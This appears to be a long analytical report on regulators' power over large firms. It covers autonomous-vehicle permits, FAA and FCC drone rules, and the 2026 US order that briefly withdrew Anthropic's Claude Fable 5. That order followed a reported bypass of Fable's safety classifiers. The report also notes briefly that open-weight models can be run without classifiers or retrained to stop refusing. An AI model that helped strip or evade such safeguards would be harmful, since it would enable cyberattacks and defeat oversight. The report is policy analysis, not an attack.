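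Fleet size appears to match the outcomes better, but this is not good evidence that growth protects a firm, because the companies differed in more than size. Regulators removed small fleets outright, restricted the medium-sized one and left the enormous one on the road. But Tesla's driver-assistance software had no self-driving permit to revoke, and NHTSA's usual remedy was a recall. Zoox was small and received an exemption anyway. Only Cruise and Waymo faced the same regulator with the same kind of permit.

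Cruise and Waymo are the most useful pair to compare because they won the same approval on the same day in the same city, and after serious incidents the DMV suspended Cruise but only restricted Waymo. Three differences could explain Waymo's milder treatment: it was much larger, nobody had been hurt in its freeway incidents, and no regulator has accused it of hiding them. Comparing one pair of companies cannot separate these explanations.

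There is some reason to give Cruise's conduct extra weight. The DMV named misrepresentation as a ground for the suspension. After the fire-engine crash in August, when the facts were not in dispute, it had asked for a smaller fleet instead. A partial restriction also relies on the company to report honestly what happens next, and after 13 October the DMV could no longer assume that Cruise would. Quinn Emanuel went further and called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". That conclusion suited its clients, because a company can replace executives who handled a meeting badly more easily than it can show that its cars are safe. The law firm did not assess the cars, but the DMV found fault with them and might have suspended Cruise even after a candid briefing.

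The regulator's powers probably explain more of the differences than any of the three. California's DMV could stop a service at once or remove part of it, and it did both. NHTSA could mostly ask for repairs, which Tesla and Waymo made. Within those limits, Cruise's concealment seems to have led to harsher treatment than a company with a known defect might have received.

There are too few cases to draw confident conclusions. By the California State Assembly's count, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, six had received a permit to test without one, and three had received a permit to deploy driverless cars. Cruise was the only company to have lost its driverless permits. No regulator has yet had to decide how to treat a company with Waymo's ridership that had seriously injured someone and then kept quiet about it.

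## Did drones already in use limit what regulators could do?

California's DMV could find every Cruise or Waymo car because each fleet belonged to one company. Small drones were harder to police, since anyone could buy one for less than $1,000 and start selling aerial photographs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, held that every commercial drone flight needed its permission, but many operators flew without it.

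In a February 2014 statement, which appears in sUAS News' *Busting Myths about the FAA and Unmanned Aircraft* (2014), the FAA said that a commercial flight required a certified aircraft, a licensed pilot and operating approval. Only one operation, in the Arctic, had met all three conditions. The FAA said its rules had "no shades of gray" and rejected as a myth the idea that it couldn't stop commercial flights because there were too many.

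The FAA often learned of a drone flight only when a member of the public or another business complained, and the first of its listed responses was a verbal warning. After a newspaper photographer in Spokane, Washington, filmed a local event with a drone from 30 feet up, Poynter (2014) reported that the agency generally asked such operators to stop rather than penalizing them.

The FAA's difficulty was finding a large number of small operators, and it would have faced this however little anyone valued their work. In the earlier worked example, the difficulty was that stopping a large firm hurts the people who use it. Few people would have suffered if a photographer had put a drone away.

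### Pirker and the meaning of "aircraft"

The FAA tried to fine Raphael Pirker, a Swiss citizen who flew a small unmanned plane around the University of Virginia in October 2011 for a client who wanted aerial video. According to the agency, Pirker flew as low as 10 feet, went through a tunnel with moving vehicles, passed within about 100 feet of an active heliport and forced someone on a sidewalk to dodge. In June 2013 it ordered him to pay $10,000 for careless or reckless operation of an aircraft, not for flying without permission.

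Pirker replied that the plane was a model and that the rule did not cover models. An administrative law judge agreed on 6 March 2014, eight days after the FAA's statement about shades of gray. The judge thought the FAA's reading would make even a paper plane an aircraft.

The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears challenges to FAA penalties, and the board reversed the ruling that November. In *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the board held that an aircraft is any device used for flight, with or without a person aboard, and noted that Congress's 1958 definition had included contrivances "hereafter invented". It sent the case back for a hearing on whether the flight had been reckless. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2015) thought both sides settled in January 2015 partly because of the long process still ahead. Pirker paid $1,100 and admitted no guilt, according to Insurance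 Journal's *Drone Pilot Who Challenged FAA Authority Settles* (2015).

The board based its decision on the meaning of one word and did not consider how many drones were already flying. It also declined to look beyond the recklessness rule, so it never decided whether the FAA could forbid a commercial flight that endangered nobody. But for eight months in 2014 the agency was enforcing its policy despite a ruling that it had no such power, which gave operators some excuse to keep flying.

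### SkyPan and the record fine

SkyPan International, a Chicago company, used a remotely piloted helicopter to take photographs for property and construction firms. Its clients included Wells Fargo and Ritz-Carlton Residences, according to Fortune (2017). The FAA accused it of making 65 unauthorized flights in crowded airspace over New York and Chicago between March 2012 and December 2014. In October 2015 the agency proposed a $1.9 million penalty. *FAA Proposes Record $1.9 Million Civil Penalty Against UAS Operator SkyPan International*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the penalty as the largest the FAA had proposed against a drone operator.

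In January 2017 SkyPan settled with the FAA for $200,000. It would owe another $150,000 if it broke aviation rules within a year and $150,000 more if it broke the terms of the settlement. It also agreed to help produce three public service announcements (FAA announcement, in sUAS News' *FAA and Skypan International, Inc., Reach Agreement on Unmanned Aircraft Enforcement Cases* (2017)). The company neither admitted nor contested the allegations. The $200,000 was the largest sum the FAA had collected over drone flights, according to AIN's *FAA, SkyPan Settle Charges of Alleged Improper Drone Flights* (2017).

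Pirker and SkyPan each paid about a tenth of what the FAA had first demanded. SkyPan paid roughly $3,100 per alleged flight, which a firm with corporate clients could perhaps have treated as a cost of doing business. But the FAA collected SkyPan's money even though it had by then issued a general rule that let companies fly small drones commercially without an individual exemption. Changing the law did not remove liability for earlier flights.

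### From exemptions to a general rule

Congress had let the FAA approve some drones before the agency finished writing rules for them. Section 333 of a 2012 aviation law allowed the FAA to decide that a drone could fly safely without the airworthiness certificate other aircraft need. The FAA began granting exemptions on this basis in September 2014, one applicant at a time, and some took as long as 215 days.

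Applications piled up, so in 2015 the FAA started using contractors and a template for requests similar to ones it had already granted. It approved 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May. By the summer of 2016 it had approved more than 5,500, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016).

Each exemption came with conditions, such as keeping the drone in sight, flying only by day and having a pilot's certificate. But the FAA did not check, before or after approval, whether holders met them, and sometimes the only address it had on file was that of the applicant's lawyer. The inspector general found some holders who flew without the certificate and others who said they had not understood the ban on night flying. One FAA office received reports that an operator was regularly flying at night, but did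 not pass them to field staff until an inspector asked four months later.

The FAA could hardly revoke an exemption for a breach it had no way to detect. Burnat and Davidson's model of AI buyers predicts that evidence will become scarce once customers are locked in, but the FAA ran short of it simply because approvals grew much faster than supervision. The agency also preferred educating operators to punishing them. The inspector general reported that by April 2016 the FAA had sent drone operators 625 educational letters, opened 30 enforcement actions and collected $22,805 in fines.

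In June 2016 the FAA published *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the general rule known as Part 107. It allowed anyone who passed a knowledge test and a security check to fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for business. The pilot had to keep the drone in sight and generally below 400 feet, and needed a waiver to fly at night or over bystanders. The FAA estimated that qualifying would cost about $150.

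The rule also grandfathered the exemption holders, letting them keep operating under their old terms until their exemptions expired or switch to the new rule. A trade group for electronics companies had asked for something similar, citing the work and expense that went into each exemption. The FAA said it had already considered each operation and found it safe. The inspector general's report, issued six months later, gives reason to doubt how thorough that review was, because the FAA had mostly relied on what applicants told it. Still, the grandfathering probably did little harm. The new rule was generally looser than the exemptions, so most holders had good reason to switch.

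### Did unauthorized flying cause the rule?

The FAA granted its first exemptions six months after losing to Pirker before the judge, and proposed the general rule a month after the settlement. The timing suggests that the case may have prompted both steps, but doesn't prove it. Pirker's lawyer, Brendan Schulman, said the case had "spurred the regulators to open new paths" for commercial drones.

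But the FAA's effort to bring small drones into the airspace began before either case, in 2008, three years before Pirker's flight. In February 2012, a month before the first of SkyPan's alleged flights, Congress ordered the agency to write a rule. The same law gave it the power to grant exemptions.

Unauthorized flying could still have led the FAA to move faster or require less of operators. The best evidence that existing operators influenced the agency is its own explanation of the exemptions. The FAA wrote that it granted them because operators and pilots were already "ready and able to operate safely" while the rule was unfinished. It did not say how many of these operators and pilots had been flying illegally, and all 5,500 exemption holders had at least asked for permission.

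There is less sign that the FAA lowered its standards. Cooley's *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016), a law firm's summary, found that the rule's operating conditions were only a little looser than those the exemptions already allowed. The main concession was dropping the requirement for a conventional pilot's certificate. The FAA's reason was that learning to fly a crewed plane does not teach someone to handle a drone, which would have been true even if nobody had flown one illegally. The unauthorized flights probably added some urgency to a rule that was coming anyway.

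### The companies that waited

Amazon and Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, took the slower route of seeking FAA certification as air carriers before they began commercial deliveries in the United States. The FAA could easily find companies like these, and they expected to need its cooperation for years, so they had more to lose than a photographer did by flying without permission.

The 2016 rule did little for delivery companies. It let a drone carry goods for payment only within the pilot's sight and, with few exceptions, within one state. The rule worked for someone photographing a roof, but not for a company that wanted to send parcels to homes several miles away. Photographers, some of whom had broken the rules, therefore got a workable law years before delivery companies did. Short flights in plain view are also less dangerous than long ones out of sight, so the earlier law may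 not have been a reward for defiance.

The FAA tested more ambitious flights in a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020, which the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes as part of a phased approach. Congress then set deadlines for a general rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA missed the first deadline, in September 2024, and published its proposal on 7 August 2025. The final rule, Part 108, was due by 7 December 2026. The White House had been reviewing it since 10 July and had not finished by 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

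One dispute over Part 108 concerns existing crewed aircraft, a much older installed base than drones. The proposal would require some of those that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, except near airports and in certain other areas. Owners of older planes would have to buy equipment or yield. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials see the rule as only a starting point for commercial scale, so companies that waited for it may have to wait for more approvals.

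### A ban that spared the drones people already had

DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, built its American customer base by selling drones that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had authorized. The FCC regulates equipment that uses radio, as drones do to communicate with their controllers, and must approve most of it before anyone can import or sell it. By late 2025, American police forces, farmers and companies were using DJI's drones widely.

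On 22 December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, a register of equipment it considers a threat to national security. Listed equipment cannot get new authorizations. The decision covered essentially all foreign-produced drones unless the defense or homeland security department cleared them, according to Wiley's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025), although McNabb (2025), in *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Drones and Components to Covered List*, called it the "DJI Ban". It also covered drones that American companies make abroad, and DJI and another Chinese maker, Autel, faced additional restrictions under a defense law that named them (Pillsbury).

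In its fact sheet, the FCC (2025) promised to act "Without Disrupting Ongoing Use of Previously Authorized Drones". It confirmed in a set of questions and answers that owners could keep flying the drones they had bought, and that shops could keep importing and selling any model it had already approved. DJI could therefore keep selling its existing models but could not introduce new ones. Even improving an old model might be impossible, because minor changes to equipment often require a new authorization (Inman, Roberson and colleagues, 2025, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*).

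The exemption is hard to explain by risk alone. A group of security agencies convened by the White House had found that foreign-made drones posed "unacceptable risks", and buying a drone before the ban does not make it safer. The FCC may have judged that grounding drones already in use would cost their owners too much. It may also have had a procedural reason, since refusing a new approval is simpler than withdrawing an old one that people have relied on. Either way, the drones already in use changed the terms of the ban but did not prevent it.

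### The exemption starts to shrink

Seven months later the FCC moved against products it had spared. On 17 July 2026 two of its offices proposed to end the import and marketing of previously authorized drones, components and video surveillance equipment from nine companies, including XAG, which makes agricultural drones. In sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026), the drone lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht reassured owners that they could still fly the drones they already owned. The FCC also planned to act against companies it suspected of selling DJI products under other names, according to *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026).

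In August the FCC proposed to ban DJI's own approved models if they had thermal cameras, aerosol systems or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. It took comments until 2 September (Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). The FCC called this equipment "military-grade", though farmers use aerosol systems to spray crops and search teams use thermal cameras to find missing people. DJI called the proposal a "total reversal" (TechRadar, *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*).

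TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reported objections from sheriffs, farmers and others. As with Uber's petitions, the percentage mostly reflects who chose to write, and drone owners had far more reason to write than anyone else. The response from Skydio, DJI's main American rival, is more informative, because it would not fully endorse the proposal even though a ban would remove its strongest competitor. The dispute was still attracting attention on 1 December, when Timm (2026) wrote in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* about everyday drones ending up on an FCC "hit list".

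The FCC exempted existing models in December, months before these objections, so the objections cannot explain that decision. They do show that users defend a product most actively when a regulator threatens something they already rely on. The exemption had avoided giving users that reason to object.

### What grandfathering protects

DJI's large installed base protected its customers more than the company. Police forces and farmers kept their drones, but DJI lost the right to introduce new models in the American market. New York's 2018 cap on ride-hailing cars had a similar effect. Lawmakers have also given AI models already on the market extra time to comply with new rules. A company that grows quickly in the hope of becoming too big to ban may protect only what it has already sold.

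Grandfathering can also make a later ban easier. In the earlier example, the regulator would not remove a fleet of 10 because doing so would cost 60 and prevent harm of only 50. Suppose it instead bans replacements, and a fifth of the remaining units wear out each year. After two years, the fleet would be down to 6.4. Removing the rest would then cost about 27 and prevent harm of 32, so the threat to remove them would be credible again. The FCC's December decision did not have this effect, because shops could keep selling approved models and the fleet could keep growing. In July and August, the FCC proposed ending those sales, which would let the fleet shrink.

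The drawback is that firms and buyers can anticipate the exemption. If they expect a regulator to exempt products already in use when a ban begins, they have a reason to get models approved early and stock up, which leaves more of the risky product in circulation. A regulator can discourage this by withdrawing the exemption later, but that punishes people who relied on its assurance. A dealer who stocked up on approved DJI drones in January 2026 was relying on the FCC's written assurance, but by August the FCC was proposing to make some of that stock unsaleable.

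## Can a government withdraw a frontier AI model after its release?

The FCC could keep new DJI drones out of American shops, but customers already owned the ones that had been sold. Most frontier AI models stay on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers use the models over the internet, so the developer can switch one off for everyone in an evening. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this on 12 June 2026, after the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

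### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had treated this line of models as dangerous from the start. In April it gave the first Mythos, which can find unknown software flaws and combine them into attacks, to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their systems before hackers had a similar model. About 40 more software companies followed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 more organizations, and that Anthropic lost some of the administration's trust by adding about 50 others. One of those was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

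On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that could help with a cyberattack. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and that officials did not object.

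On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Accounts differ on why Jassy raised the problem. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he mentioned it on a call about something else, while a source told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*).

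Officials spent Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 1 p.m. Washington time they gave it 90 minutes, according to Axios. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with senior officials and argued that they had misunderstood the finding. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's older models stayed available.

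Anthropic had no licence that the Commerce Department could revoke, so the department created a licence requirement after the launch. It apparently did so with an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. The department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Using the export laws to control who may use an AI model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

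Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that one regulation the department cited covers military-intelligence uses by specified countries, whereas the order covered everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident. The essay also mentions that the export rules have an exception for widely disseminated software. If it applied to Fable, launching widely would have given Anthropic a legal defence as well as a political one. But Anthropic complied with the order while it negotiated, so the exception did not keep the model online.

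The Commerce Department also acted without an interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that none was required. The department adapted an old power to a new product in about a day, whereas regulators in the ride-hailing cases that lacked a clear rule usually spent months or years getting one.

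### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government said hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Its letter gave no details, but a White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused.

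Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow. It said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It thought no developer could yet make a model impossible to trick, so applying this standard to every developer would stop all new frontier models. It also objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That number probably describes everyone who could have used Fable, since few people can have come to depend on it in three days. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

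Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that two weeks of further testing supported its view, because several weaker models had found the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable prevented very little harm, because anyone could get the same help from models that stayed online. The government would then have revoked too quickly, the opposite of what Justice Douglas feared in 1961.

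### Pressure to lift the order, and the terms of return

On 14 June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter asking for the controls to end, SC Media reported. More than 100 people signed it. According to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026), they argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than hurt them. They said companies were using these models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and attackers would not wait for them to do so.

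Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington the same day, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without an agreement. On Thursday, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling the order a significant new use of export controls and asking how it would affect other AI companies.

The order also conflicted with a programme the administration had been running since July 2025 to sell American AI systems to allies, as Axios noted in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A foreign government that had just watched Washington cut off a model overnight had an obvious reason to buy elsewhere, a risk that Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes.

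On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, while the restrictions on Fable stayed in force. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

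Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis of the 30 June letter, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable new models and computing power for their research. It acknowledged that it was already doing some of this. Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

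Fable therefore returned under something close to a conditional licence, which it did not have at launch. But Lutnick's letter set no criteria for withdrawing the model again and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Did the government show that its threat was credible?

Anthropic had no doubt that the Commerce Department was serious. It carried out a complete shutdown within nine hours of receiving a 90-minute warning, although investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and it was preparing to go public. It then made changes it had resisted on the phone. On this reading, the government has shown that it will withdraw a frontier model and that doing so works.

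A sceptic would say the government gave in after 18 days. It had first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, but it settled for a fix for one bypass technique and a promise of cooperation. Security experts, members of Congress and foreign customers had given it reasons to back down. Other developers might conclude that they only have to wait for the government to give in.

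Restoring permission while a fault remains would be a better sign of a regulator's weakness than the length of the suspension. A suspension meant to get a fault repaired should end once the company repairs it, and Transport for London was right to license Uber again after Uber changed its practices. Anthropic did make a repair before the suspension ended, but it also wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that good, the new classifier may have served mainly to let officials end the dispute without admitting a mistake.

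The pressure and the repair came in the same fortnight, so their timing cannot show which explanation is right. The government did keep both models offline for another ten days after the first talks failed, which is some evidence of resolve. The forecasting company FutureSearch did not expect a quick retreat. Its median date for Fable's return was 22 July, and it thought the return could plausibly take until the end of January 2027. One cloud analyst, by contrast, told Fortune (2026) that the two sides would settle their dispute within 48 hours, and was also wrong.

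Even if the government was fully prepared to keep Fable offline, three features of the case make it a weak test of whether scale protects a company:

- Fable was three days old, and nobody had yet had time to rebuild a business around it.
- Anthropic's older models were still available, so the government took away the newest part of the service and left most of it running. It has never tried to withdraw every Claude model at once.
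- The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order, but officials might have been more patient with a company they liked.

A threat can also be credible without making companies safer. The smaller firm in the earlier worked example spent money on safety only because this made it less likely to lose its licence. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, and had let the American and British governments test the safeguards, but it still lost the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and fixed or paused Fable. Another person expected that "companies will not screw with the White House" from then on. Rival developers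 could learn from this that they should answer officials quickly, but they could not learn which safeguards would keep their own models online.

### What Fable's users lost

When Fable was withdrawn, developers found automated jobs frozen halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to other models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to an Axios report on Fable's expected return. Businesses that had built Fable into their products had little legal protection, because most contracts for AI services did not address government orders. Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day outage was longer than those that service credits usually cover, but may have been too short to let a customer cancel.

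The shutdown's effect on programmers' output was too small to detect. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the shutdown as a natural experiment. It compared 297 developers who had used Fable in its first three days with 8,908 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and never Fable. It measured their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and in particular the share merged within seven days. Anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday, should drop out of the comparison.

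Before the shutdown, 82.3% of the Fable users' pull requests listed Fable as the model that had helped write them. During it, 0.9% listed Fable and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could easily be zero. These developers also kept up their pace, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's launch, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards.

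An actual withdrawal like this one helps distinguish real disruption from mere pressure on the regulator. These programmers lost little because they could select a good substitute from a menu. Even after Fable returned, only 26.9% of their pull requests named it. Anthropic had by then capped subscribers' use of it unless they paid extra, so price may explain some of the fall.

Hua's measure would miss other kinds of harm. Developers merged about 93% of their pull requests even before Fable came out, which left little room for improvement, and 95% of the merges in a sample were by the person who had written the request, so better code would not necessarily raise that rate. The study also covers public software projects, not the security teams whose work the open letter was about. And because it measures the loss of a three-day-old model, it is weak evidence of what would happen if a government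 withdrew a model that companies had used for a year.

### GPT-5.6: holding a model back

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, about a month after the company began showing it to officials. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source in the article said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had planned to stagger the release but had not expected such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

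OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* on the decision reported that the company had clearance for a full launch by 7 July. A White House official, however, said that "no such permission is required or granted", citing an executive order of 2 June that ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration.

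| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Public use before the government acted | Three days | None |
| What the government did | Issued an order backed by criminal and civil penalties | Made a request |
| Wait for general access | About 19 days | 13 days from the limited launch |
| Known changes | New classifier, promises of cooperation | "Many changes", not specified |

Holding GPT-5.6 back probably did less harm than recalling Fable. In both cases the public went without a better model for two or three weeks, but the GPT-5.6 delay interrupted hardly anyone's work because few people had started using it, though one early tester, the head of a chatbot company, wrote of starting to "go insane without it" after losing access. OpenAI's foreign customers also had less reason to worry about losing something they had already paid to install.

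Delaying every model can still cause more disruption overall than recalling the few that turn out to have a problem. Suppose a government could either hold every new model for 13 days or recall one in ten for 18 days. Over ten models, the delays would take away 130 days of use and the recall would take away 18. A day of recall would have to be about seven times as disruptive as a day of delay for the two policies to cause equal disruption. Hua's results suggest that the ratio was far lower for programmers who lost Fable. However, the calculation leaves out any harm a dangerous model does before its recall, which could outweigh everything else if the model can help attack a bank or a power grid.

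The two cases are not independent either. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its limited release voluntary, but the White House made its request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced OpenAI's main rival to shut down its best models. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati describe a "new normal" for companies about to release such models. OpenAI had been talking to officials since before the Fable order, so it might have agreed anyway. Still, if the recall made the later request harder to refuse, then holding back GPT-5.6 went so smoothly partly because the government had just gone through the difficulty of recalling another company's models.

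The comparison shows that the US government can do both, at least for a few weeks. It cannot show how much easier one is than the other, because the companies, their models and their relations with the White House also differed.

### Italy and ChatGPT

Three years earlier, in 2023, Italy's data-protection authority had blocked a much more popular AI product, ChatGPT, over OpenAI's use of personal data, and OpenAI cut off Italian users. The authority wanted the company to explain what it did with people's data, let them object, and keep young children off the service. OpenAI made changes, and ChatGPT returned within weeks. The authority later fined the company, which challenged the fine in court.

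The Italian authority was enforcing a privacy law that already applied to OpenAI, and it published what the company had to do to restore service. Lutnick's order had neither advantage. But Italy's decision was smaller, because its block left ChatGPT running everywhere else. OpenAI lost one national market for a few weeks and could end the block by adding notices, forms and age checks. Complying was easy, as it was for Uber and Tesla when California threatened to suspend them.

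Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT to compare software developers there with developers in other European countries. According to Hua's summary, they found that the overall output of experienced developers did not change. Hua's own study, which covers a switch to a slightly weaker model rather than the complete loss of ChatGPT, also found little effect on experienced programmers. The effect of a block might be different now, because few people had organized their work around a chatbot in 2023. Programmers are also probably better than most people at getting around a block.

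### When the government is the customer

The US government needed Claude for its own reasons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out using them to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American business. This barred the military from using Claude, and contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the label in court, Herrera and Nolan report.

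The Pentagon got time to replace Claude, while Fable's customers lost access within hours of the June order. Federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, about four months into the dispute. The government seems to have found it hard to do without the company's models, even while denouncing the company.

The Pentagon's reliance on Claude did not lead it to shield Anthropic, although the economic argument suggested that a ministry would normally protect a supplier it relied on from regulators. That reliance affected how quickly the government would give Claude up, but not whether it would start a dispute. It may even have helped cause the dispute, because a department that depends on a model has a strong interest in controlling the terms of its use. Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts, according to Bove, so each side could use the other's dependence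 to press for better terms.

A phase-out is still a form of revocation. The government reduced the disruption to its own work by giving the Pentagon time to find a replacement. It could have done something similar for the public in June, such as blocking only security-related requests while Anthropic trained the new classifier. Officials who thought Fable was an immediate danger would have had little interest in this, but if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the government didn't need to act immediately.

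### Models that nobody can recall

Everything the government did to Fable depended on Anthropic's control of the model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it with ordinary software and a powerful enough computer. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights to itself, but other developers, including several in China, publish theirs for anyone to download.

Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back. It can delete the file from its own website, but copies remain on other people's computers, and it has no list of who holds them. It can change the licence, but a licence restrains only people who are willing to follow it. The developer also cannot repair the model as Anthropic repaired Fable. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own servers and check each request, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifier out. They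 can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

A government could still order websites and cloud companies to stop offering the model, forbid businesses to use it, or fine the developer. These measures would mostly affect law-abiding users, because the people the government worries about most are the least likely to obey. In the worked example, a product at a scale of 6 did harm of 30 and cost 24 to stop, so the regulator stopped it. If four fifths of that harm came from people who would ignore a ban, a ban would prevent only 6 of harm but still cost up to 24, because ordinary users would lose the product. The regulator would then have good reason not to ban it, and the developer would know this before publishing the model.

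For these models, the decision has to come before the weights are published. A developer can leave time to reconsider by first offering the model over the internet for a few months, as Anthropic did with Fable, and publishing the weights only if nothing goes wrong. During those months, a government could still have the model switched off.

Withdrawing a model like Fable can also push people towards models that nobody can withdraw. When Fable disappeared, some of its customers switched to Chinese models, and many of the best of these have published weights. A company that has lost a tool overnight may well prefer one that it can keep on its own computers. Unlike the old drones, which the FCC could expect to wear out, copies of a model remain usable, although people may lose interest in them when something better comes along.

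## Can investment alone tie a regulator's hands?

An order from Washington took Claude Fable 5 offline in an evening. But another AI company, xAI, still runs a power plant without an air permit in Southaven, Mississippi, after more than a year of complaints from residents. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX. The plant's gas turbines supply a data centre, and AI companies spend much of their money on data centres.

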